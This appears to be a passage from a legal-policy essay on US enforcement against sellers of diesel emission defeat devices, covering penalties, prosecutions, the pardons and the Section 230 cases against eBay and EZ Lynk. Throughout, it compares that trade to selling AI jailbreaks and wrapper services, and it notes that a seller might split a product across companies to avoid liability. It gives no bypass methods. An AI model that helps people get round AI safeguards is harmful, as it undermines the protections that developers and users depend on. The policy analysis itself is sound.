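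An owner with a failed filter and a repair bill for thousands of dollars is also a sympathetic defendant. *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars* (Marquette, 2026) quotes President Trump saying he had noticed that "they were arresting people for fixing their car". This confuses repairing emission controls, which the Act already allowed, with removing them. But it shows how easily an enforcement campaign can lose public support once people think it is aimed at owners.

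### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

*The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, offers a test for this choice. It argues for placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The seller of a delete tune can prevent the harm by not selling it, at little loss to society, because a tune that only disables emission controls has hardly any lawful use. The truck owner can prevent it by leaving the filter alone, but that becomes expensive once the filter fails.

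If an owner thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5,911 penalty, the expected cost is about $6, far less than the price of a new filter. Pursuing enough owners to deter the rest would cost far more than pursuing the sellers.

I would accept this argument only in part, because truck makers may be able to prevent some of the harm more cheaply than sellers can.

 They could build emission systems that break less often, and EPA's focus on the aftermarket does nothing to encourage this.

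Reinier Kraakman, another legal scholar, asked in a 1986 article on "gatekeepers" when the law should penalise people who could block someone else's misconduct by refusing to help. One of his conditions is that penalties on the wrongdoers themselves don't work well enough, which is plainly true of truck owners. Another is that a refusal reliably stops the misconduct, even if the wrongdoer can look for other suppliers. Makers of delete tunes fit this condition less well. Writing a tune takes skill and EPA found only 32 makers, but if one closes, its customers can try the other 31. Kraakman's typical gatekeepers, such as accountants and lawyers, also have an honest business to protect, while a firm that lives off delete tunes may prefer to move its assets out of reach and carry on.

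Under Kraakman's test, wrapper services are better targets than sellers of text jailbreaks, who are poor targets because their customers can find free jailbreaks that work about as well.

Going after sellers alone also leaves the demand in place, and new sellers can profit from it. EPA's logic doesn't apply in a state that already inspects vehicles regularly. Checking for a missing filter there takes little extra work, and the state can refuse to register the truck without an investigation or a lawsuit. An AI developer that monitors its own customers' accounts is in a similar position.

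### What owners and sellers may lawfully change

The Act lets a mechanic disable an emission control to fix it or to reach another part, provided the control works properly afterwards. Owners don't have to use the carmaker's own parts for repairs. Congress also made an exception for converting vehicles to cleaner fuels.

Many modifications, such as a sportier exhaust, neither restore the original design nor obviously defeat it. Since 1974 EPA has generally left people alone if they had a "reasonable basis" for concluding that a change would not increase emissions. In 2020 it replaced the 1974 policy with a more detailed one, which asks for documents that exist before or at the time of the sale or installation. The law firm analysis in Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) lists the policy's six examples of a reasonable basis:

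- restoring the vehicle's original configuration
- relying on a parts maker's statement that its part performs identically
- emissions tests that show compliance
- sound engineering reasons to expect lower emissions
- a certificate from EPA's own voluntary programme, which covers only light vehicles
- an approval from California

The 2020 policy does not bind EPA, and it does not protect changes to the diagnostic system, even harmless ones. EPA also compares a repaired control with the original design, not with its condition when the truck arrived. If a truck arrives with its emissions controls already removed or disabled, the mechanic is therefore safest restoring them or declining to work on them. Even so, SEMA, the trade association for makers of specialty car parts, generally welcomed the policy because its members could use test data as a defence. That defence depends on an accepted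 test, which AI safeguards don't yet have.

California runs the best-known approval process. Makers of add-on or modified parts must show, through tests or engineering analysis, that their product keeps the vehicle within its emission limits and does not interfere with the diagnostic system. California requires approval only for parts sold, advertised or installed in the state, but EPA accepts its approvals nationally. EPA (2026) says approval takes 12 to 18 months, whereas a California spokesperson quoted by Arnold & Porter gave an average of 90 days. The two may be measuring from different starting points.

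On June 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*. It directs EPA to explain what repairs owners may make and to consider other organisations' testing programmes as alternatives to California's. EPA must also "consider deprioritizing" civil tampering cases against people who try in good faith to return their own vehicles to the original configuration. This doesn't cover someone who installs a delete tune, because that takes the vehicle further from its original configuration.

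EPA responded on July 1. In a letter to manufacturers, EPA (2026) confirmed that people may temporarily disable controls during a repair, and repeated that the tampering ban applies to owners. In a second letter, EPA's enforcement chief, Hall (2026), accepted SEMA's emissions testing programme. Parts makers and sellers may "ordinarily rely" on a SEMA certificate as evidence that a part does not harm emissions, though EPA can still examine individual cases. SEMA says this makes sales possible in every state except California.

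A trade association that certifies its own industry's products has a conflict of interest, but the parts must pass the same emissions tests that the carmaker used to certify the vehicle, so a delete tune should fail. SEMA had designed the programme around the 2020 policy, which already accepted this kind of testing, so the letter mainly gives parts makers more certainty.

Politicians claimed more for these changes than the documents support. According to Aftermarket Intel's *Trump directs EPA to protect right to repair personal vehicles*, EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said at the signing that the agency would not go after people fixing their own vehicles. The letter to manufacturers contains no such promise, and EPA said its July actions did not change the law or reduce anyone's obligations. Arnold & Porter concludes that the actions add little to existing policy. The Justice Department's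 decision in January to drop criminal tampering charges was a much bigger change.

### "For off-road use only"

Sellers have long labelled defeat devices "for off-road use only" or "competition only". The label doesn't change what the product does or what the seller should know about its use. EPA found that sellers had used the competition claim for most or all of the products behind its estimate of how many pickups had their emissions controls removed. Hundreds of thousands of pickups cannot all be used only for racing, and many of the companies could not show that any of their products went solely to racers. "Off-road" is no better an excuse, because EPA applies similar bans to off-road motorcycles, farm machinery and other nonroad vehicles. Labelling a jailbreak "for ethical hacking" would likewise not protect its seller under a should-know standard if the customers were plainly using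 it for something else.

Real racers have a stronger complaint, because many of them compete in converted road cars. The Act does not cover vehicles built and used only for competition, but EPA's position is that the Act does not allow anyone to remove the emission controls from a certified road vehicle to race it. The agency chooses not to pursue owners who can show that they use the car only in competition and no longer drive it on public roads.

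SEMA and racing groups object that people have converted road cars into race cars for decades and that Congress never meant to regulate race cars. They have backed a bill, the Recognizing the Protection of Motorsports Act, that would legalize these conversions and the parts for them. EPA's leniency doesn't satisfy them, because the agency could withdraw it and because it protects racers but not parts suppliers. The 2020 policy doesn't help them either, because it excludes converted race vehicles and their parts.

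The objection is reasonable for cars that stay on the track, since they add little to national pollution, but it does not justify selling the same parts to anyone who ticks a box saying they race. An exemption could require sellers to check that a buyer races and to keep records of the sale. Genuine racing suppliers would have some extra paperwork, while sellers of delete tunes would lose most of their customers.

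## EPA's cases against sellers and the end of criminal prosecution

From fiscal year 2020 to fiscal year 2023, EPA ran a national initiative against aftermarket defeat devices, aimed mainly at the businesses that make and sell them. It began under President Trump and continued under President Biden. In January 2026, with Trump back in office, the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal cases over this conduct, though civil cases can continue. In July, Trump pardoned nine people the department had prosecuted.

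### From website to settlement

One of EPA's largest cases was against Rudy's Performance Parts, a North Carolina business owned by Aaron Rudolf. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) links Rudolf to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 defeat devices between 2014 and 2019.

Sellers have to advertise, and investigators can read the same adverts as customers. When a federal court in Washington sentenced Rudolf in April 2024, the prosecutor pointed to a public website that offered his services. EPA's air enforcement division had also sent a formal request for information, the usual way to get a company's sales records. EPA can use those records to count the devices the company sold and so calculate the maximum penalty it could face.

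The government and the company then usually negotiate a settlement, with a penalty that depends partly on what the company can afford. Settlements restrict what the company may do afterwards. When Sinister Diesel, a California parts maker, pleaded guilty in August 2023, it agreed with EPA to pay $1 million, set up a compliance programme and stop making, selling or installing defeat devices. Savage (2025), in *Testimony of Justin A. Savage*, told a House subcommittee that several settlements also require companies to get California's approval before selling a product anywhere in the country. Savage represents parts makers and their trade association, SEMA, and was speaking against the prosecutions.

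Overdrive, a trucking magazine, reports that DieselOps and Orion Diesel lost by default in a federal court in Michigan, which imposed a $10 million penalty on the companies and another $455,925 on their owner. The government may have trouble collecting that much from companies that never defended the case.

Rudolf faced a criminal case in Washington over about 300 installations and, at the same time, a civil case in North Carolina that covered much more of the business. The judge in Washington asked why the government hadn't brought the criminal case where Rudolf lived. The prosecutor replied that people in Washington could see the website too, and the judge said this felt like forum shopping. The judge also complained that the government seemed to be "getting two pounds of flesh" for the same conduct. In September 2024, ten years after the first of the sales, EPA announced that Rudolf and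 the company would pay $7 million in civil penalties and $3 million in criminal fines.

### Cases, fines and prison terms

During the initiative, EPA completed 172 civil cases, with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases. The criminal cases led to a total of 54 months of incarceration, $5.6 million in penalties, $1.2 million in restitution and $438,000 for environmental projects. Criminal cases were only about 9% of the total, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026).

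The average civil penalty was about $323,000, but the amounts varied widely. Flo~Pro and Thunder Diesel agreed to pay $1.6 million, Fleece Performance agreed to pay $190,548, and a small seller called Double R Diesel settled with EPA for just under $10,000.

Few defendants spent long in prison. The total was 54 months across 17 cases, or about three months per case. In 2022 a court sentenced Matt Geouge, who had sold over 14,000 defeat devices, to a year in prison, which is probably more than a fifth of that total. The court also ordered Geouge to pay $1.2 million to the tax authorities. That amount matches the restitution figure for the whole initiative, so the restitution was probably all for unpaid tax and not for pollution.

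### About $40 per device

Dividing a seller's penalty by the number of devices it sold gives a rough price per device.

| Seller | Penalty | Devices | Penalty per device | Share of the current cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudy's | $10 million | More than 250,000 | About $40 | 0.7% |
| Premier Performance | $3 million | 64,299 | About $47 | 0.8% |
| Geouge | $1.3 million | More than 14,000 | About $93 | 1.6% |
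| Keystone Automotive | $2.5 million | 15,621 violations | About $160 | 2.7% |
| Street Diesel Performance | $500,000 | 456 | About $1,100 | 19% |

The Keystone figures come from Green Car Reports and count violations, which may not correspond exactly to devices. The Rudy's total includes criminal fines, and its civil penalty alone averaged $28 per device. The cap is now $5,911 per device and was somewhat lower when these companies made their sales. At the current cap, 250,000 devices could have cost Rudy's almost $1.5 billion.

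In this small sample, the two biggest sellers paid the least per device and the smallest paid the most. One likely reason is that the maximum penalty grows with every sale, while the amount a company can pay does not. If a law fined jailbreak sellers per sale, the fines would probably exceed what they can pay sooner, since one person with few assets can sell thousands of subscriptions.

Whether $40 is enough to deter a seller depends on the profit from each device, and those figures are rarely public. The fines look small in the cases where courts heard about earnings. According to prosecutors, Jonathan Achtemeier's company made $5 million in gross profit between 2018 and 2021 from removing pollution-control software. The court fined him $25,000, about a week's worth of that profit, and sentenced him to four months in prison, probably the harsher penalty. Barry Pierce of Idaho, one of whose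 companies took in $14 million in 2018 and part of 2019, also got four months in prison and shared a $1 million fine with his retail businesses.

Although EPA's policy was to concentrate on sellers, a fleet owner could pay far more per vehicle than a large seller paid per device. Tim Clancy pleaded guilty to tampering with at least 13 vehicles that his logistics company operated, and the court fined him around $100,000. That is up to $7,700 per vehicle, nearly 200 times what Rudy's paid per device.

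A case costs a seller more than the fine. The seller also has to pay lawyers, and a company that depends on delete tunes may lose more from an order to stop selling them than from the penalty. A warning alone has no such effect. EPA says it told Geouge in 2015 that the products were illegal, but Geouge kept selling them, and the prison sentence came seven years after the warning.

### Did tampering fall?

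Nobody appears to have measured whether tampering fell. EPA reports its cases and penalties, training for inspectors from 26 states, and more than 30 presentations to trade associations and other groups. It says the cases achieved "measurable pollutant reductions" but gives no measurement. According to Savage, EPA announced in August 2023 that it had met the initiative's goals, and it returned the work to its ordinary enforcement programme. It had resolved more than 130 cases, but that number doesn't show how many owners kept their filters.

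In its best-known pollution figure, EPA estimated that defeat devices sold for certain diesel trucks after 2009 and before 2020 would lead to more than 570,000 tons of extra NOx and 5,000 tons of extra soot over the trucks' lifetimes. The figure describes the problem the initiative set out to tackle, though it is easy to misread as the pollution the initiative prevented.

Schaeffer (2025), who once ran EPA's civil enforcement office, defended the initiative before the same subcommittee as Savage. In *Testimony of Eric Schaeffer*, he averaged the NOx total over 2009 to 2019 and got more than 50,000 tons a year, over twice what Louisiana's power plants released in 2024. His yearly figure is too high if the total covers the trucks' whole lifetimes, because many of those trucks stayed on the road after 2019.

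The earlier estimate of 550,000 modified pickups is also a weak baseline, because it adds up a decade of sales. Even if every seller had closed in 2020, those trucks would have lacked their emission controls until somebody repaired or scrapped them. To find out whether the initiative worked, researchers would need yearly sales of defeat devices before and after it, or roadside tests that compare newer trucks with older ones. EPA could repeat its 2020 study for later years, but the study would again cover only the sellers EPA had investigated.

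Without such data, we have only hints. Rudy's was so large that stopping its sales must have inconvenienced a lot of buyers, at least for a while. But Schaeffer said in September 2025 that anyone could find many businesses advertising these products online within a few minutes, and attached examples. So the trade had survived, but we can't tell from adverts whether it had shrunk. A campaign against jailbreak sellers would also start without this kind of data.

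### A warning light as a "monitoring device"

The part of the Clean Air Act that covers vehicles provides only civil penalties. To bring criminal charges, prosecutors relied on Section 113(c)(2)(C), which makes it a crime to knowingly tamper with a "monitoring device or method required to be maintained or followed" under the Act. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Prosecutors argued that a truck's onboard diagnostic system, which turns on the warning light unless a delete tune stops it, is a monitoring device. On this theory, reprogramming the system so that it didn't report a missing filter was a felony, even though removing the filter was only a civil offence.

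Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) finds it absurd that Congress would have punished the lesser violation more severely. The firm also argues that Section 113 is part of a system of rules for factories and power plants. Their operators must keep emission monitors accurate, and the government relies on the readings to check whether plants obey their limits. Tampering with those monitors is close to lying to the government. A truck owner has no emission limit to report against and, on the firm's reading, no duty to keep the diagnostics working. The diagnostic system checks whether the parts that clean the exhaust are working but doesn't measure the emissions themselves.

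EPA once took a similar view. In a 1993 memo that Savage attached to his testimony, an EPA lawyer told the agency's criminal enforcement staff that they still could not prosecute repair shops for tampering with vehicle emission systems. The memo is awkward for the government, but it is less decisive than Savage suggests. The same lawyer wrote that another provision of Section 113(c)(2), on false statements, could apply to fuel companies, whose duties come from the vehicle part of the Act. So even in 1993, the lawyer did not treat Section 113(c)(2) as completely separate from the vehicle part.

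The trial courts sided with the prosecutors. In *United States of America v. Tracy Coiteux* (2024), which involved a woman who owned a repair business in Washington state with her husband, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington held that the criminal provision covers any monitoring device required anywhere in the Act. The judge reasoned that a device that monitors emission controls is a monitoring device in the ordinary sense of the words, and that both Congress and other courts had described onboard diagnostics that way. The government also did not need to show that Coiteux knew the conduct was illegal, only that she knew what she was doing. According to Schaeffer, three district courts rejected the defence's reading. In one of them, a Virginia judge noted that Congress had told EPA to require these diagnostic systems.

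The harder question was whether anyone is "required to maintain" the diagnostics. Coiteux argued on appeal that carmakers must install them but that nobody has to maintain them once the vehicle is sold. EPA's career lawyers disagreed in an internal memo, described in CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. They found "multiple respects" in which the law does require maintenance, and argued that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as at the time of sale. The ban on tampering, which forbids anyone to knowingly disable the system, gives them some support. But a duty not to disable something is not quite a duty to maintain it, so the defence had a serious argument on this point, and no appeals court ever ruled on it.

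The theory also applied only to vehicles that were required to have onboard diagnostics. In one of the earliest cases, from 2018, the government dropped the charges after it found that the trucks were not subject to that requirement.

### Were the prosecutions fair?

Savage's main complaint is that the government began treating tampering as a crime without telling anyone, after decades of treating it as a civil matter. Congress had not changed the relevant law since 1990, and EPA issued its public alert describing this tampering as a crime only in late 2020. Savage says Coiteux's conduct took place before any such public statement. That overlooks the indictments of people connected with a Pennsylvania hauling company, which Savage's own testimony dates to 2018, though a small repair business could easily have missed them.

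He also objects to how investigators treated small businesses. Armed officers raided the family home of Jonathan Long, a Navy sailor who repaired trucks in a home garage, at dawn. Long faced six felony charges but, after lengthy litigation, pleaded to a misdemeanour and received probation, home confinement and a fine of $88,514. In the Sinister Diesel case, EPA declined to tell the company's lawyer which sales were lawful, and investigators later used hidden cameras and wiretaps. These are a defence lawyer's accounts, but even a reader who accepts the government's legal theory may think some of the methods excessive.

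Some of Savage's other arguments are weaker. He claims that the theory would make it a felony to drive with the check-engine light on. The crime is to falsify, tamper with, render inaccurate or fail to install a monitor, and a driver who ignores a warning light does none of these. He also suggests that the Biden administration used the theory against truck enthusiasts because many of them support Trump. Schaeffer replies that EPA made defeat devices a priority in 2019, during Trump's first term. Prosecutions did rise under Biden, and Savage says that EPA's file on one defendant contained many of the man's political statements. It would be improper if those statements influenced the case, but Savage offers no proof that they did.

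The best practical argument for criminal charges is that civil penalties were often low. A large seller can treat $40 per device as a business expense and recover it from customers, which it can't do with a prison term. Geouge had ignored a direct warning and could hardly claim ignorance. The complaint about fair notice is much stronger in Coiteux's case, because the conviction rested on a reading of the law that EPA's own lawyer had rejected in 1993.

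Congress could have avoided the dispute by making it a crime to sell defeat devices. It did not, so prosecutors relied on a disputed reading of an older provision, and new officials could abandon that reading without changing the law. Prosecutors who stretch an old statute to cover jailbreak sellers would take the same risk.

### How the criminal cases ended

Troy Lake, a diesel mechanic, pleaded guilty to conspiracy after disabling the pollution monitors on hundreds of commercial trucks, and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Guillén (2026), in *Diesel mechanics queue up for Trump pardons*, describes how Lake told a new neighbour, the political consultant Jeff Daugherty, over dinner that he would soon report to prison. Daugherty decided to get him a pardon. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming also took up the cause, and Trump pardoned Lake in November 2025, after he had served seven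 months.

The pardon strengthened doubts inside the Justice Department. CBS News reports that Adam Gustafson, a senior official in its environment division, had approved some of the pending indictments but changed his mind after reading the arguments in Coiteux's appeal. After the pardon, he began asking prosecutors to justify their charges. On January 21, 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered them to drop all pending criminal cases and bring no new ones. Jeffrey Hall, EPA's new enforcement chief, also told staff to stop criminal investigations of this kind.

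The Justice Department said it was using its discretion and wanted to avoid "overcriminalization of federal environmental law", in a public statement quoted in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'* (Guillén, 2026). CBS News reported that the order to end the prosecutions affected more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations. Prosecutors had obtained the indictments in several of those cases in 2025, after Trump returned to office.

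Andy Mergen, who spent years as an appeals lawyer in the department's environment division, told CBS News that the memo was "essentially a confession of error", an admission that the government should not have brought a case it had won. The Solicitor General normally decides, after a rigorous review, whether to confess error, and Mergen doubted that the department had followed the usual standards.

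A jury convicted Coiteux of conspiracy and eleven violations of the Clean Air Act, but the government dropped the case while the appeal was pending. *United States v. Coiteux et al*, an entry in the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' case tracker, lists the outcome as dismissal with prejudice, so prosecutors can't bring those charges against her again. The dismissal also meant that the Ninth Circuit would not rule on the prosecution's legal theory, and a later administration could try that theory against other defendants.

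Rudy's benefited next when a court ended its probation early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines on March 12, 2026, according to its law firm (Sidley, 2026). The government did not oppose the request. The company's final bill was therefore below $10 million, so the figure of $40 per device is, if anything, too high.

On July 3, Trump announced that he was pardoning six people who had gone to prison, or were about to, for "fixing their car". The list the White House released that evening had 11 names, according to Fortune (2026), and nine of them had faced charges over emission controls, including Rudolf, Geouge, Achtemeier, Pierce and Clancy. Few had been fixing their own cars, and Guillén reports that the number of vehicles or devices in these cases ranged from about a dozen to hundreds of thousands.

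Trump's description comes closest to fitting people such as Mackenzie Spurlock, an Alaskan mechanic who admitted to removing the emission controls from at least 20 diesel vehicles. In *Sullivan Welcomes Presidential Pardon for Wasilla Diesel Mechanic Unjustly Prosecuted*, Sen. Dan Sullivan's office argues that the changes kept local businesses' vehicles running in extreme cold. That is a reason to make emission systems that work in Alaska, and perhaps to show Spurlock mercy, but it has little to do with a company that sold 250,000 devices.

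The pardons also give other sellers reason to think a conviction may not last. Geouge had been sentenced four years earlier, so his pardon mainly cleared his record.

Trump pardoned Ryan and Wade LaLone, two brothers from Michigan who had pleaded guilty to conspiracy over the remote reprogramming of diesel engines. The pardons did not cover Ryan LaLone's company, which had not finished paying a $750,000 fine and may still owe the rest.

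### What survives

Selling a defeat device is still illegal, and the Justice Department says it will pursue civil cases "when appropriate". Since about nine in ten of the initiative's cases were civil, EPA could in principle continue most of the work, but it is less clear whether it will. According to National Law Review, staff cuts at the department and fewer referrals from EPA may have reduced the number of civil lawsuits in 2025, but it is too early to identify a trend.

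A future administration's Justice Department could still prosecute sales made now, because the time limit for bringing charges is five years. It would first have to persuade a court that the monitoring-device theory is right, and defendants would cite the department's own change of position in their defense.

Other criminal laws still apply. Less than a month after the January announcement, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a tampering conviction, but the defendant had not challenged the Clean Air Act theory and also faced several unrelated charges. In eastern Washington, prosecutors had charged a defendant with both tampering and smuggling. According to a defence filing, they planned to seek a new indictment instead of dropping the case. Prosecutors can bring smuggling charges against a seller who imports illegal parts, but not against one who makes them in the United States.

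Many states have their own bans, which federal policy doesn't remove. EPA had encouraged states to enforce them. EPA enforcement official Belser (2020) sent the agency's study of tampered pickups to associations of state air regulators and urged states to work with EPA's regional offices. National Law Review reports that many states are now increasing enforcement.

State inspections can catch truck owners, whom EPA rarely pursues, but trucks cross state lines. California inspects heavy trucks that drive on its roads, including those registered elsewhere. In January 2026, EPA disapproved the programme for out-of-state and foreign fleets, according to National Law Review.

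## When a marketplace or software platform answers for what others sell

A firm that writes delete tunes needs somewhere to advertise them and some way to deliver them. The US government has sued eBay over listings for defeat devices, and EZ Lynk over a product that let drivers download delete tunes written by other firms. Both companies invoked Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of what others post, and both won in the trial court in 2024. The government dropped its appeal against eBay, but in August 2025 it persuaded an appeals court to revive the case against EZ Lynk. Jailbreak sellers rely on the same kinds of companies, so it matters how the courts decided when Section 230 applies.

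### The three steps of Section 230

The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the trial courts that heard both cases, applies Section 230 in three steps. The law protects a defendant if:

1. the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website, an app or a cloud server
2. the claim rests on information that somebody else provided
3. the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

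Defendants usually pass the first step easily, and judges have applied it to the shopping sites of Walmart and Amazon. The second step is harder because a company loses its protection if it is partly responsible for creating or developing the information. In the Second Circuit, a company is partly responsible if it contributes "directly and materially" to what makes the information unlawful. One company failed this step because it paid researchers to obtain confidential phone records and then sold the records to its customers. An advertising network failed because it recruited affiliates that used fake news sites, paid them and advised them on edits. A site that only displays and arranges unlawful posts keeps its protection, even if it fails to remove them.

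Congress chose this rule because no service could check millions of posts, and a service that could be sued over each one might restrict lawful speech to be safe. The drawback is that a platform can know about an unlawful listing, leave it up and still have a defence to a civil claim.

Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and intellectual property. The criminal law exception would matter more for defeat devices if the Justice Department had not stopped pursuing criminal tampering cases.

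### eBay and the meaning of "sell"

In September 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice sued eBay, alleging that it had sold, offered or caused the sale of more than 343,000 aftermarket defeat devices (*Justice Department Files Complaint Alleging Environmental Violations*). At the current cap of $5,911 per device, the penalties could have reached $2 billion. The lawsuit also covered pesticides and paint removers.

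In *United States v. eBay Inc* (Merchant, 2024), a federal judge in Brooklyn dismissed the government's entire case. The judge found that eBay had not sold anything, so the Clean Air Act claims failed before Section 230 was considered, although the case is known as a Section 230 victory.

The Act doesn't define "sell". The government argued that to sell is to exchange something for money, and that eBay does this when it takes a buyer's payment. eBay replied that a seller must own or possess the goods, and Merchant agreed. eBay never owns or handles the parts on its site, and its user agreement says that vendors are not its agents. Merchant also relied on an older case in which the jeweller Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeits. The appeals court in that case held that the fraudulent vendors were the sellers. The government pointed out that buyers used to arrange payment with the vendor and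 now pay eBay, but Merchant did not think this made eBay a seller. The claim about offering to sell failed for the same reason.

The remaining question was whether eBay had "caused" sales, which the Act also prohibits. The government said that eBay helps sellers write listings, steers shoppers towards products with search results and emails, collects the money and guarantees delivery. Judge Merchant answered that this explains why someone would sell defeat devices on eBay, not why they would sell them in the first place. This is the least convincing part of the ruling. A small firm may have no other practical way to reach buyers across the country, in which case eBay's help does cause sales that would not otherwise happen. But the government's reading had no obvious limit, since delivery companies and banks also help sellers make sales.

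The paint removers show how much a law's choice of verb can matter. The law on those products also bans introducing them into commerce. *eBay Isn't Liable for Merchants' Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, reports that eBay could not define that phrase to the court's satisfaction. Judge Merchant found that eBay could plausibly have broken this ban, so Section 230 decided the outcome. The judge held that eBay's automatic messages and payment software were neutral and contributed nothing to what made the products unlawful, and that the government was in effect blaming eBay for leaving other people's listings up.

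To hold marketplaces liable for listings of AI jailbreaks, Congress would have to prohibit more than "selling" them and create an exception to Section 230. States could pass the broader prohibition, but they couldn't create the exception, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws.

Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the government asked for more time on its appeal because the new acting Solicitor General had not decided whether to go ahead. It called the issues "significant" and "potentially far-reaching". In April it dropped the appeal, so no higher court has reviewed Merchant's definition of "sell", and other judges are free to reject it.

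### EZ Lynk and the makers of delete tunes

EZ Lynk's Auto Agent plugs into a vehicle's diagnostic port. A phone app connects the device to the company's cloud service, where outside firms and individuals store the tunes they have written. The driver picks a tune, and the Auto Agent installs it. EZ Lynk gave the writers free software for making tunes and required them to buy "tokens", which paid for time to exchange data with drivers. The government did not allege that EZ Lynk itself wrote any delete tunes.

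EZ Lynk argued that its system could not be a defeat device, because it has no effect on emissions without somebody else's tune. The Second Circuit found this irrelevant, because drivers do use the system with tunes, and some of them disable their emission controls as a result. Other firms also sold the system bundled with delete tunes. One of them, a repair business owned by EZ Lynk co-founder Bradley Gintz, charged $1,349 for a bundle. The court thought that these sales, together with the online posts and adverts the government had collected, could show that disabling the controls was a principal effect of the system.

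Prestige Worldwide escaped this reasoning. Gintz and the other co-founder, Thomas Wood, own the company, which bought Auto Agents from EZ Lynk and sold them to distributors. In *United States v. EZ Lynk SEZC*, the trial judge, Vyskocil (2024), dismissed the claim against Prestige because the Auto Agent, a plug-in device, can't defeat anything by itself and the Act does not ban selling one piece of a banned part. The government did not appeal this point, though it might well have won. If a product's effects in use are what count, the Auto Agent has the same effects whoever sells it. The ruling gives sellers a reason to split a product between several companies so that none of them sells the whole thing. A jailbreak seller could try this by selling the chat software through one company and the bypass through another.

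Vyskocil and the appeals judges considered the same allegations and disagreed most over Section 230. GDP Tuning, which made delete tunes, had said on social media that it collaborated with EZ Lynk during the system's development. EZ Lynk had also previewed the system for another maker, Power Performance Enterprises (PPEI). Vyskocil saw this as collaboration on the platform, not on the tunes, and called the government's argument "guilt-by-association". In her view, Section 230 protected EZ Lynk because it distributed tunes that other people wrote.

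The Second Circuit drew the opposite inference. EZ Lynk had worked with PPEI about two years before the system's launch in 2016 and had shown it the updated device before a second launch in 2018. PPEI also helped run EZ Lynk's Facebook forum, where it assisted drivers who had trouble installing its delete tunes. The judges thought this could mean that EZ Lynk had courted the makers of delete tunes and worked with them to ensure that the tunes ran on its system, which would make it more than a neutral go-between.

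On the judges' reasoning, a platform risks losing Section 230 protection if it works with the people who make unlawful software. It can host that software, charge for delivering it and know what it is for without losing the protection. When the judges explained why EZ Lynk might be a contributor, they did not rely on its hosting of the tunes, its free writing software or its tokens. They used its staff's approving reactions to customers' posts to show what the company knew, which is a separate question from whether it contributed.

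The inference is open to challenge because software companies routinely show new products to outside developers before launch and, by the court's own account, the two firms "went on to create" delete tunes afterwards. Much therefore depends on what EZ Lynk knew of their plans at the time. EZ Lynk can raise its Section 230 defence again once both sides have gathered evidence, although PPC Land's *DOJ demands Apple, Google and Amazon unmask 100,000 car app users* describes that defence as disposed of.

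The court also left open whether software counts as "information" under Section 230. It noted that two other appeals courts have treated software as information, one in a case about a malicious app in Apple's App Store.

### A demand for 100,000 names

In March and April 2026, the government sent subpoenas to Apple and Google for the details of everyone who had downloaded EZ Lynk's app. It asked Amazon and Walmart for the names and addresses of people who had bought the device. Together the requests covered at least 100,000 people. The nearest precedent PPC Land found was a 2019 order about a gun-scope app, which affected just over 10,000.

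The government said it wanted witnesses who could describe how they had used the system. It also argued that users had given up any privacy interest in their details by giving them to the company and accepting its terms. EZ Lynk's lawyers replied that nobody needs to identify every user to find out what a product does. Some customers use it only to read fault codes or track a fleet.

Two civil liberties groups that had taken different sides on Section 230 both objected to the subpoenas. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had joined a brief supporting EZ Lynk in the appeal. Tom McBrien of the Electronic Privacy Information Center had argued that the law should not protect a company that deliberately markets its product for unlawful uses. But McBrien worried that the government could use an ordinary civil lawsuit to get every customer's name without the constitutional protections that apply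 to a search.

The objection is serious because any customer who had installed a delete tune might have broken the tampering ban. A list of users would therefore identify possible defendants as well as witnesses. EPA rarely pursues individual owners, but that policy could change.

In June the judge ruled that neither EZ Lynk nor the technology companies had to provide users' identifying information (Brewster, 2026, *Court Halts DOJ Overreach In EZ Lynk Case*). Names may still turn up in the company's communications with customers, so the order doesn't guarantee anonymity. The two sides were also due to discuss a narrower request, perhaps for the most active users. Privacy Guides' *DOJ Stopped From Requiring Apple and Google to Hand Over the Data* (2026) quotes EZ Lynk's lawyers, who said the full list would have had "low marginal utility". They were probably right, because a few dozen willing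 witnesses could explain how drivers use the system, and the government already had hundreds of forum posts to start from.

Investigators of a jailbreak seller would face the same temptation, and the customer records could be much more revealing, since they might include everything a person had asked the chatbot. A request for information about the seller is easier to justify. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Ediz Atas*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, a video game company sued an alleged seller of cheats and five unnamed defendants. Early in the case, Epic asked for permission to subpoena Google, Discord, PayPal, Stripe and several other companies. Companies like these may have records that identify a seller even if they aren't liable for what the seller does.

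### What a warning changes

Section 230 gives a platform little legal reason to act on a warning. It doesn't cover copyright claims, so copyright owners could test in court whether ignoring warnings can make a company liable. Record companies led by Sony sent the internet provider Cox well over 100,000 notices that its subscribers were pirating music, and Cox disconnected very few of those subscribers. In 2019 a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. An appeals court later threw out that sum but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the piracy.

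In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox v. Sony*, holding that a company is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. Copyright owners can prove that intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. A company is not liable merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far in ruling out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

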